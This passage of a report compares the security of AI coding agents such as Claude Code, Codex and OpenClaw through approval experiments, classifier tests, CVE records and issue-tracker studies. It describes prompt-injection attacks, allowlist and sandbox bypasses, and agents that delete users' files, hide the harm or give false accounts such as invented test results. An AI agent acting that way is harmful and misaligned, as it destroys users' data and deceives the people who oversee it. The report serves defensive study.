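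Users who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions as carefully. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

Anthropic's most direct evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which it ran through a research vendor. The testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%).

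Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The experiment is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they face many prompts, but it probably overstates the advantage of auto mode. Someone paid to finish a task in a test environment has less to lose than a developer working with their own files. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the classifier is known to be weak on plausible commands that the user didn't quite authorise. Anthropic reported the 89% without saying how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same study.

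Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the risk in an ordinary session.

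Two outside firms tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones so that Anthropic could improve the classifier. Apollo then tried a second set that Anthropic had not had access to. On that set, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks that Anthropic had been able to study.

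In July, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% worked in Codex with auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access, so auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks worked against the latest Claude models, so the test gives little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

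### From an option to the default

Anthropic announced the change of default on 7 August 2026. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to choose it, though Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their accounts.

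By late November, the default covered interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the main exceptions are:

- Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, start in Manual mode.
- Automated runs without a user also start in Manual mode as of version 2.1.302. Nobody is there to answer, so Claude Code refuses anything that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it.
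- Users who had already set a different default keep it, although Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch.
- Administrators can turn auto mode off, and sessions with older models that do not support it start in Manual mode.

In September, OpenAI's recommended setting for most tasks in the ChatGPT app still asked the user for approval. But the internal settings it published in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) turn on auto-review for its own staff and don't let them turn off the sandbox. Its network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

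### What a sandbox does that an approval cannot

A reviewer judges each action individually, while a sandbox applies the same limits to everything inside it, so each catches problems that the other misses.

Suppose a user asks an agent to run a project's tests, and a package the tests use contains malicious code that looks for passwords. A person or model reviewing the request has only an ordinary test command to judge, and would probably approve it. A sandbox without network access stops the code from sending the passwords out even if the reviewer approves the command.

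Anthropic described a case from its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A sandbox that allows that site for normal work would have let the upload through, but auto mode blocked it and asked the user what to do.

Sandboxing can also remove the need for many approvals. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argued that an agent could work more freely inside fixed limits, as long as these covered both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent can still send out whatever it can read, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files outside the project.

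Codex relies first on its sandbox, and 92.8% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot never reached its reviewer, Auto-review. Claude Code now relies first on its reviewer, a classifier, and the local sandbox is optional. Without the sandbox, a shell command that the classifier wrongly approves runs with all the rights of the user's account. In Codex, a request that Auto-review wrongly approves also runs outside the sandbox. Auto-review never checks actions inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the user's unsaved work in the project folder.

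Claude Code users can combine the sandbox with the classifier. With the sandbox on, commands have no network access by default. The agent lists the sites a command needs, the classifier judges the list together with the command, and the harness opens only those sites for that command. Users can also add a boundary outside the product. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents prototype tools that run every command from Claude Code or Codex in a separate Linux sandbox, with access only to the folders and sites the user has chosen.

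### Is it a problem that fewer people check?

Anthropic gains from fewer approval prompts. It reports that teams using auto mode propose about 25% more code changes, and it sells models meant to work for hours without interruption. A sceptic could reasonably say that the company removed a human check from its default settings because the check slowed the product down, then published its own tests to justify the decision.

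The change is a loss for someone who reads every prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A shared classifier also creates a risk because an attacker who finds a command it misjudges can try the same command on every user, whereas individual reviewers make different mistakes.

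The human check that auto mode replaced was often weak or absent. People who click through prompts by habit are probably safer with the classifier, and the experiment's result is large enough to be credible despite considerable doubt about its design. People who had turned off the prompts altogether have the most to gain. But the new default doesn't automatically apply to users who had set bypassPermissions as their default, and Anthropic has not reported how many of them switched. Even an imperfect classifier would add protection to OpenClaw's defaults, and owners can get one by running OpenClaw with Codex as its harness. OpenAI uses Codex's sandbox and auto-review together to run persistent agents of this kind internally.

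In Kiro's review mode, which Amazon released in November 2026, a second model approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it isn't sure. This would cut the number of prompts and might make people read the remaining ones more carefully. In Anthropic's experiment, however, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so having fewer prompts may not be enough. Users of Claude Code rejected plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because a plan describes what the agent intends to do in a way they can judge. The remaining prompts may therefore need to look more like plans.

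## What do the vulnerability records show?

Stack.watch's *Openclaw Openclaw* page listed 608 CVEs for OpenClaw in the US National Vulnerability Database by mid-November 2026, and its *Anthropic Claude Code* page listed 29 for Claude Code in late June. Much of this roughly twentyfold gap comes from how many people searched each product for flaws and which fixes left a public entry, so the totals alone don't show that OpenClaw is less secure. Developers of both products have had to fix similar flaws, including checks that misread shell commands, local services that accepted connections from hostile web pages, and sandboxes that programs could escape.

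### OpenClaw's own count

According to Steinberger's figures in OpenClaw's post on its early months, GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for the project between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them (41%) and closed 746 as invalid. The remaining 28 were probably still under review. Of the 109 reports rated critical, the maintainers published 14 and closed 95.

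These numbers come from an interested party, since Steinberger leads the project, set the trust model by which the maintainers reject reports, and was defending OpenClaw's security in his post. Outsiders can check only the published advisories, and his figure for those is consistent with two other counts. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, counted 470 between 31 January and 15 April. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, counted 602 by 15 May. Steinberger's 535 is almost halfway between them. The three counts imply that OpenClaw was still publishing four or five advisories a day in mid-May, although Steinberger wrote that the number of incoming reports had dropped significantly. Both can be true, because an advisory appears some time after the report that prompted it.

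Nobody outside the project can judge the 746 closed reports, since they stay private. OpenClaw's 57% share is at least believable for a popular project in 2026. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty in January because worthless reports had swamped them. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports (56%) from Anthropic's automated search for flaws in other people's software.

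Steinberger's claim that 87% of critical reports were invalid may overstate how often reports submitted as critical were invalid, because maintainers can change an advisory's rating on GitHub. A report submitted as critical that turned out to be real but less serious may be counted as high or medium, while a rejected report probably keeps the rating its author gave it.

Other published totals for OpenClaw differ because they measure different things. By mid-February the project had published 73 advisories, and Fort's company had found about a fifth of them. Li and colleagues found that public trackers listed just over 100 advisories and just over 10 CVEs by April, when more than 400 advisories had been published.

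| Date in 2026 | Count | What it measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-February | 73 | published advisories | Fort |
| April | over 100, and over 10 CVEs | entries in public trackers | Li and colleagues |
| 15 April | 470 | published advisories since 31 January | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| 30 April | 535 | published advisories since 10 January | OpenClaw |
| 15 May | 602 | published advisories since 31 January | Zhang and colleagues |
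| mid-November | 608 | CVEs for OpenClaw itself | stack.watch |

The May figure counts GitHub advisories and the November figure counts CVEs. Not every advisory receives a CVE, so the last two rows do not show that publication almost stopped after May. stack.watch gives 638 for everything the project makes, including add-ons and other tools.

### Where the flaws are

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the 470 advisories by the part of the system that contained the flaw. Just over half were in the gateway (121) or in the connections to chat apps (119). These parts control who can talk to the agent, and OpenClaw ranks that control first among its defences. The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high.

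According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, an attacker could use fake device credentials to get around the gateway's limit on failed logins and keep guessing a weak shared password (CVE-2026-41333). This was a practical danger for some owners because the gateway had at one time accepted a single letter as a password. GCVE also describes a flaw that let someone work out the gateway's access token from text that OpenClaw sent to model providers, even though the owner had never typed the token into a chat (CVE-2026-32897).

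OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and the code for each one checks separately whether a sender is on the owner's list. Several of these checks had the same fault: they relied on a detail that senders could change. CertiK's *openclaw security report* reports more than 60 bypasses of such lists. Many were minor. For example, GCVE gives a score of 2.3 to CVE-2026-41382, which let people into Discord voice channels that the owner had restricted. A raw total counts this flaw the same as a critical one in the gateway.

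A further 77 advisories concerned the rules for which shell commands may run. Suwansathit and colleagues traced them to the single assumption that OpenClaw can tell what a command will do by reading its text. But the shell accepts many spellings of the same command, and some harmless-looking programs can start others. One flaw, CVE-2026-22169, let a local user launch a different program without approval through an ordinary sorting program, but only if the owner had changed the default settings by adding the sorting program to the list of safe commands. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026), a bulletin of 1 May that covers 31 flaws, lists it.

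Approvals could also go wrong when the harness applied a person's response to the wrong command. OpenClaw lets owners approve a command by reacting to a message in the chat app Signal. In versions before 2026.7.1, the harness could link a reaction to unrelated text with a pending command (CVE-2026-100598), so even a careful owner might have approved a command without seeing it.

The container sandbox accounted for 39 advisories, 2 of them critical and 14 high. Some of the flaws in Cyera's Claw Chain were also in a sandbox. stack.watch lists a later sandbox flaw of a common type, in which OpenClaw checked that a file path was inside the sandbox and then acted on it a moment later. If another program changed the path in between, a command inside the sandbox could delete, create or rename files on the owner's disk (CVE-2026-100597). Owners who had turned on the sandbox to limit damage therefore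 had less protection than the settings implied.

Scores for single flaws also understate what an attacker can do with several. Suwansathit and colleagues showed that the flaws in three advisories, none rated above high, could be combined to turn one request by the model into full control of the machine without a login.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concerned the text that the model reads. That number is a poor measure of prompt injection because OpenClaw doesn't count hostile text that misleads the model as a vulnerability unless it also lets someone cross the trust boundary. Other projects define vulnerabilities differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable with OpenClaw's. For example, *AgentLens* (2026) lists a CVE in Roo-Code, an open-source coding agent, for poisoned comments in the code that the agent retrieves (CVE-2026-81833). It also lists two in Aider, another open-source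 coding agent, for attacker-supplied coding guidelines that led the agent to write insecure database queries.

### Is OpenClaw typical of open-source frameworks?

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between libraries, which a programmer builds into a larger application, and complete agents such as OpenClaw, which run with all the permissions of the person who starts them. This distinction helps explain why the vulnerability records of open-source projects differ so much.

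Langflow is closer to OpenClaw because people run it as a server. Its best-known flaw, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in, and has a severity score of 9.8. In May 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Both projects have therefore had trouble with services that strangers could reach without the owner expecting it.

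LangChain has no gateway to protect, and developers who build applications with it decide who can use them. CVE-2025-68664, a serious flaw from December 2025, was in the code that saves and reloads data. An attacker who could shape that data might make the application reveal its secrets. Software libraries have long had this kind of flaw, but few of OpenClaw's recorded flaws resemble it. OpenClaw is typical of projects that users run as an always-on service, though its hundreds of advisories on chat connections come from a feature that most other frameworks don't have.

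### The Trail of Bits audit

Most of the advisories came from outsiders who chose for themselves where to look. In September 2026, OpenClaw reported on a broader search by the security company Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an automated summary of OpenClaw's recap, lists 24 confirmed flaws across 27 private advisories. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support version.

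The same few causes lay behind many of the 24:

- Permissions did not always follow a request through several steps, so a task begun by someone with limited rights might later run with wider ones.
- Parts of the code used different internal names for the same thing, which let a rule written for one name miss another.
- OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one, as in the sandbox flaw that stack.watch lists.
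- Agents that ran for a long time kept access after someone had revoked it.

An example of the last of these outside the agent itself is a flaw that OpenClaw fixed that month in ClawHub, its registry of skills. Someone who had first published a skill for an organisation could still transfer, delete or restore it after losing their role there (CVE-2026-100604).

Most of these causes matter little to one owner with one agent but a great deal to a team. Steinberger wrote in the spring that most of the project's hardening was against threats from multiple users, which most people never face. Version 2.0 has since added shared sessions, so more people will face those threats.

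The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review each finding before it reaches a project's maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects in its first week. OpenAI has close ties to OpenClaw, and OpenClaw itself wrote the public account of the results. But the company that did the audit is independent of OpenClaw, and OpenClaw had no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own code.

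The absence of critical findings in the audit is weak evidence of progress. Only 14 of the 535 advisories published by April were critical, and at that rate an audit with 24 findings would be expected to contain fewer than one. The small number of high ratings is stronger evidence. In the spring, 54 of the 121 gateway advisories were rated high or critical, compared with 2 of the 24 audit findings. This only hints that the worst flaws were gone, because different people assigned the ratings and the audit covered more than the gateway.

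### Claude Code and the other commercial agents

Of the 29 entries for Claude Code, 12 are from 2025 and 17 are from 2026, up to 21 June. Two concern Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app. The entries cluster around the points where the harness decides whether to ask the user for permission.

In nine entries, Claude Code misread a shell command and so skipped a prompt or restriction that should have applied. In one of them, it misread a command using "find", a program for locating files, so hostile text in the model's context could lead to commands running without the user's confirmation (CVE-2026-24887). OpenClaw's 77 advisories on command rules also result from misread shell commands.

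Seven entries concern the question Claude Code asks when someone first opens a project, whether they trust it. In each, files in the project could take effect before the user answered. The most striking is CVE-2026-33068, which let a project's settings select bypassPermissions and skip the trust question altogether in versions before 2.1.53. This undid the protection that stops a stranger's project from switching off permission prompts. Another flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a project send the user's Anthropic API key to an address specified in the project before the question appeared.

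Claude Code's optional sandbox has also had vulnerabilities. Before version 2.1.64, a command inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project. The harness, which ran outside the sandbox, would then follow the link and write there (CVE-2026-39861). Neither the command nor the harness could have written there on its own. A similar flaw, CVE-2026-55607, lasted until version 2.1.163, and GitLab rates its severity 8.8.

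The earliest entry, from 2025, is a flaw in Claude Code's extension for code editors, which listened for connections on the user's computer. A malicious web page could connect to the extension and read files through it (CVE-2025-52882). OpenClaw's gateway had the same weakness in early 2026 (CVE-2026-25253). A company with professional security staff and a hobbyist working largely alone had both assumed that only trusted programs would connect from the same machine.

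Other commercial agents have had comparable flaws. Codex relies on its sandbox more than the others do, and CVE-2025-59532 was a flaw in that sandbox. In versions up to 0.38, the sandbox could allow writing in a folder chosen by the model, although it still blocked network access. Cursor, a closed-source code editor with a built-in agent, asked for approval before the agent changed certain settings files but not before it created them (CVE-2025-54135). Claude Code's sandbox had nearly the same flaw, because it protected its settings file only if the file already existed (CVE-2026-25725). *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) lists flaws in Google's Gemini CLI that let attackers run code and steal data unnoticed, and others that misled the user about what a command would do.

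Public evidence about closed agents is thinner. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agents. One agent fixed bugs in code on GitHub, and the other was a platform on which customers built their own agents. The testers could run their own commands on the servers behind both, and in each case the container around the agent gave too little isolation. The GitHub agent's developers had relied on a list of permitted commands and on the user's approval. The testers got past the list by using permitted programs that could start others, and they hid instructions in text that a human reviewer would not see. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that stricter development and review had not prevented the weaknesses familiar from open-source agents. Two tests cannot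 show how common such weaknesses are, but they suggest that a closed agent with few public vulnerability records may still be insecure.

### Why the totals cannot rank the two groups

The number of known flaws depends heavily on who is looking for them. OpenClaw was the most closely watched agent project in the world, and Steinberger called every CVE against it "a career trophy". One company's search produced a fifth of its early advisories. In the last twelve days of February, the project published 150 advisories, more than twice as many as in the previous two and a half weeks. Both the code and the number of people searching it were changing quickly.

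The number of recorded flaws also depends on the tools used to find them. Zhang and colleagues ran two standard code scanners on 217 publicly known OpenClaw flaws. With their usual rules, Semgrep found 21.7% and CodeQL 13.8%. With rules written for agents, Semgrep found 66.8% and CodeQL 75.1%, but on the current code the new rules raised so many false alarms that people would have to sort them by hand. OpenClaw uses both scanners to check changes, so unless it has written its own rules, many flaws of this kind would get through. *AgentLens* describes three runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, worked alone and found none, two and two of 20 known OpenClaw flaws. As search tools improve, the totals for any product will rise even if its code stays the same.

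Open code makes all of these methods easier to apply. Someone studying a closed agent usually has to test it from the outside or reverse-engineer the program the company ships.

The way CVEs are assigned also distorts the records. Outside organisations can assign a CVE to a flaw without the maker's involvement. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative did so for an authentication flaw in OpenClaw, according to GCVE, and VulnCheck supplied the record for another. Several organisations competing to number flaws in one famous project will produce more entries than a company that numbers its own.

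Duplicates also raise the totals. GitLab's *Advisories for Nuget/Openclaw package* includes an OpenClaw advisory that its publisher later withdrew as a duplicate. One tracker lists ten CVEs separately, under *openclaw clawdbot Vulnerabilities*, because they carry the project's old name. Adding CVEs and GitHub advisories together may count the same flaw twice, because one finding can have both, as Anthropic notes about the flaws Claude finds in other software.

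Claude Code's total is also unsettled. The tracker that separates Clawdbot from OpenClaw has two pages for Claude Code, which spell the vendor's name differently. In June, *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* listed 34 CVEs and *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* listed 26. In July, another tracker's page, *claude_code*, listed 65. Depending on which page is used, OpenClaw has between about nine and twenty-three times as many CVEs as Claude Code.

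A flaw may also have no entry at all. When a maker fixes a program that people install, it has to tell them which version to get, usually through a CVE. When Anthropic or OpenAI fixes its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the company has little reason to publish anything. Most of what could go wrong in the cloud versions of Claude Code and Codex would be fixed this way. Errors by the models that approve actions would also go unrecorded, since nobody would expect a CVE for each dangerous command they let through. A maker can record server fixes if it chooses to, as OpenClaw did in September when it published several CVEs for ClawHub two weeks after fixing the public service.

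Finally, OpenClaw has a larger attack surface. It connects the agent to 15 messaging platforms, a registry, a browser and a permanent server, and Claude Code has no equivalent for many of these parts. A fair comparison would divide each product's number of flaws by its amount of code or number of users, but neither figure is public for both products.

### Comparisons that hold up

The type of flaw is the most reliable basis for comparing open-source frameworks with commercial agents, because one careful description of a flaw is enough to establish its type. The types match closely enough to rule out the idea that company-made agents avoid a class of mistake that hobbyists make.

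| Type of flaw | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| A local service accepts a hostile web page | CVE-2026-25253 | CVE-2025-52882 |
| A check misreads a shell command | CVE-2026-22169 | CVE-2026-24887 |
| An approval step fails | CVE-2026-100598 | CVE-2026-33068 |
| A program gets out of the sandbox | CVE-2026-100597 | CVE-2026-39861 |
| Secrets leak | CVE-2026-32897 | CVE-2026-21852 |
| A stranger passes as a permitted chat contact | about a quarter of advisories | no entry in the list to June 2026 |

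The last row shows a difference in design. OpenClaw takes orders through chat apps, so it has to recognise people across many services, while Claude Code mostly takes orders from whoever is at the keyboard. Claude Code's typical flaw involves untrusted project folders, which reflects its use as a coding tool. Anthropic has added remote control from a phone, which could bring more of OpenClaw's problems to Claude Code.

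Severity scores allow only a rough comparison. OpenClaw's CVEs average 6.8, and Claude Code's average 7.1 on the page that lists 34. Low-rated flaws are more likely to receive a CVE in OpenClaw, which lowers its average, so the difference does not show that Claude Code's flaws are worse. Scores also vary by source, and the sandbox flaw that GitLab rates 8.8 has a score of 7.7 on the page that lists 65. A gap of a few tenths between two products is therefore not meaningful, but readers can still use the scores to distinguish a flaw that needs an unusual configuration from one that needs only a network connection.

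In June, CISA's list of exploited flaws included one flaw in Langflow but none of the 34 CVEs for Claude Code, although three of those had public attack code. One entry on that list is stronger evidence of harm than hundreds of unexploited CVEs, but the list includes only exploitation that someone has noticed and reported.

Time to fix would be a good measure, but it usually cannot be calculated because the records leave out when the maker learned of the flaw. The records do show the delay between a fix and its public entry, which varies widely for both products. Anthropic patched the editor extension on 13 June 2025, and the CVE appeared 11 days later. Another Anthropic flaw, in the check on trusted web addresses, became public in February 2026, at least four months after the version that fixed it (CVE-2026-24052). OpenClaw repaired the login-limit flaw in version 2026.3.31, and the CVE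 appeared on 23 April. The CVEs for the Signal and sandbox flaws appeared only on 26 September, though the fixes were in a version numbered for July.

A long delay is less dangerous if users already have the fix. Claude Code updates itself in its standard installation, and Anthropic forced users off old versions because of at least one flaw. OpenClaw released security updates every few days in its busiest period. The German technology site heise stopped reporting each one and, in *Constant patching*, advised users to check for updates regularly, if not daily. Owners who did not check would have kept running versions with publicly described flaws.

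## What do public issue trackers show that vulnerability records leave out?

Public issue trackers, where users report problems with a program and its makers can reply, record much of the damage that agents do by accident. Such damage rarely gets a CVE, because no attacker crossed a trust boundary. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 205 from GitHub issues and only 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Most of the reports were about agents made by companies, including 97 about Claude Code and 61 about Codex.

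### What OpenClaw's users reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines complaints about OpenClaw on Reddit and GitHub. The researchers gathered more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 in 13 Reddit forums. Two language models screened every post, with instructions to err on the side of keeping posts. The researchers then read the 1,218 posts that both models had flagged and kept 162. On GitHub, they started with the 358 issues that carried a security label and kept the 180 that described a concrete weakness, of which 137 were closed and 43 were still open.

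To test the screening, Akhond and colleagues also read 500 posts that one or both models had rejected, and found none that belonged in the study. That check could still have failed to detect a miss rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 120 missed reports among the roughly 24,000 discarded posts, so they treat their counts as minimums.

Two people then coded each item independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed exactly on 96.6% of items. They matched the reports to the CWE list, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and found 521 instances of 59 types.

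| Category | Instances | Share | Example from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% | an agent posted on its owner's Discord and Instagram without permission |
| Exposure of data | 96 | 18.4% | misconfigured gateways leaked keys and chats |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% | a hostile email could make the agent run commands |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% | software that developers had installed took their cloud credentials and SSH keys |
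| Secrets | 35 | 6.7% | logins and keys sat in plain text files |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% | a service accepted connections from outside the machine |
| Resource use | 18 | 3.5% | an agent retried a failing task for six hours while its owner slept |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% | an installation kept no audit log |

The shares reflect what people chose to write about. A Reddit post yielded two weaknesses on average and a GitHub issue about one, so Reddit supplied 63% of the instances. Some posts also repeat warnings instead of describing events. The sentence that gave the study its title describes what a malicious email "could" do, and another post cites more than 900 exposed gateways, which its writer probably did not count alone. Akhond and colleagues treat all of these as reports of concerns, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. Their sample also misses companies that run OpenClaw privately and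 owners who never noticed a problem.

Even so, injection accounts for a sixth of the instances, while few of OpenClaw's advisories concern the text that the model reads. The difference is partly because the study's injection category also includes ordinary failures to check input. But users also worry about prompt injection, and OpenClaw does not count most of it as a vulnerability.

Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of security advice from the Reddit comments. The most common was limiting what the agent can access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the machine (17%) and monitoring what it does (14%). They read this as a sign that users are making up for missing or weak safeguards in OpenClaw. Its sandbox is off by default, which fits that reading.

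### From report to fix

When OpenClaw's agent asked for approval, owners could not easily see what it was about to do (issue #23939). The fix made the control panel display pending actions and require an explicit decision. According to OpenClaw's documentation from March 2026, the gateway announced each request to the owner's connected apps, the owner answered in the panel or the Mac app, and the gateway passed the answer on. By July, according to OpenClaw's design notes, requests could also reach the approver by private message in a chat app.

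The nearest CVE, NIST's *CVE-2026-28473* (2026), describes a flaw in versions before 2026.2.2 that let people without approval rights approve commands. This fits the CVE system because someone exceeded their permissions. In #23939, by contrast, the right person made the decision but had too little information. The fix helps only owners who have turned on approval prompts.

Issue #27697 was about OpenClaw logging too little for an owner to work out afterwards whether hostile text had steered the agent. The fix made the agent's actions easier to trace. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) covers almost the reverse problem. Versions before 2026.2.13 copied text from strangers into the logs without cleaning it, so an AI model that later read the logs could mistake that text for instructions. An owner needs both fixes, because a complete log is of little use if an attacker can write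 to it.

In a third issue, #24152, the project tightened the separation between chat channels so that data from one was less likely to appear in another. Akhond and colleagues do not report how long any of these fixes took.

### Accidents with Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic runs a public tracker for Claude Code on GitHub. Outsiders can read the complaints there, but they cannot inspect the fixes because the code is closed. They can inspect fixes in OpenClaw and Codex.

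Several of the worst complaints on the Claude Code tracker are about deleted files. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes issue #12637, from November 2025, in which the agent mistakenly created a folder named "~". When it later tried to remove the folder, the shell interpreted "~" as the user's home directory, and the command deleted that instead. In December, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis of a similar accident that wiped most of a user's Mac. Claude concluded from the user's log that Claude Code had included the home directory in a list of project folders to delete.

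yurukusa (2026), a developer who offers a tool that blocks such commands, listed further issues in April. One user reported losing about 50 GB in 1,500 files. Another reported that auto mode had approved the deletion of every SSH key on the machine without a prompt. These are users' own accounts, and yurukusa had reason to pick dramatic ones. But a wrongly approved deletion is the kind of miss that Anthropic's own tests of auto mode would predict.

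Zhong and colleagues used a broader sample, covering 13 agents from February 2024 to March 2026 and leaving out cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. An AI agent did much of the labelling, and the researchers reviewed its work by hand.

In 42% of the incidents and attacks, the harm reached files outside the project. Where the outcome was known, some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40% of cases. Users could not rely on the agent to report the harm. Where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Most users noticed the harm at once, but about one in ten discovered it only later, and they depend on the kind of log that #27697 asked for.

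Attackers played a small part. Prompt injection contributed to 21 of the 290 reports, while in 130 the model took a wrong action without any hostile text. In 56 reports the model did not follow the user's instructions. In 28 of those, the harness had dropped the instruction while compacting a long conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot solve that problem, because the model no longer receives the instruction.

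The 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex cannot be used to rank the two products, because neither company's number of users is known for the period and Claude Code's tracker was almost four times the size of Codex's in December 2025.

### Settings that surprise users

Some complaints concern software that works as documented. In *Codex can read sensitive files outside the CWD without approval*, a Hacker News thread from November 2025, a user had understood OpenAI's documentation to mean that Codex needed permission for any work outside the project folder, but the default sandbox does little to restrict which files Codex can read. The user cited Codex issue #5237 on the subject and called OpenAI's approach "highly irresponsible". There was no vulnerability to record because nobody had broken through the sandbox, but a person who misread the documentation the same way might have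 kept passwords where the agent could read them.

Permission rules can also mislead users. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its shell commands. A user who had forbidden the agent to read a file could reasonably believe the file was safe when the agent could still read it with a shell command.

A related problem in 31 reports was that approval prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. In one example, a user asked Codex to change a word in a file outside the project. Codex displayed a dense script and offered to stop asking for approval of the editing program that the script used. Accepting would have approved much more than that one change.

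Users complain at least as much about limits that are too strict as about missing ones. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined 3,864 bug reports that the makers of Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had closed by 12 December 2025. They traced 160 of them to permissions or security mechanisms. In 133 of these, the agent lacked rights it needed or a restriction blocked it. The other 27 involved mishandled data or badly assigned privileges. Users notice at once when a limit stops their work, but they may not notice a missing limit until it causes damage.

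The complaints about strictness matter for safety because people respond by removing the protection. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 reports to sandboxes that did not suit the work, for instance because they blocked a project's tests. Some harnesses then offer to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. Codex's strict default carries this risk, which its documentation alone would not reveal. Letting the agent act without prompts is also risky, since 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had done so.

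Zhang, Uddin and colleagues classed only 66 of the 3,864 bugs (1.7%) as security bugs, and the share was almost the same for Claude Code (1.6%) and Codex (1.8%). That count is not comparable with the 180 issues in the OpenClaw study, which Uddin also worked on. The OpenClaw study started from issues with a security label and included open ones. Zhang's team started from all closed bugs and generally did not count a model's mistake as a bug unless it recurred consistently, so its security total would leave out many accidental deletions. The team did find 38 reports of changes the user had not requested and 45 of agents claiming to have done work they had not done.

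### Costs and unanswered reports

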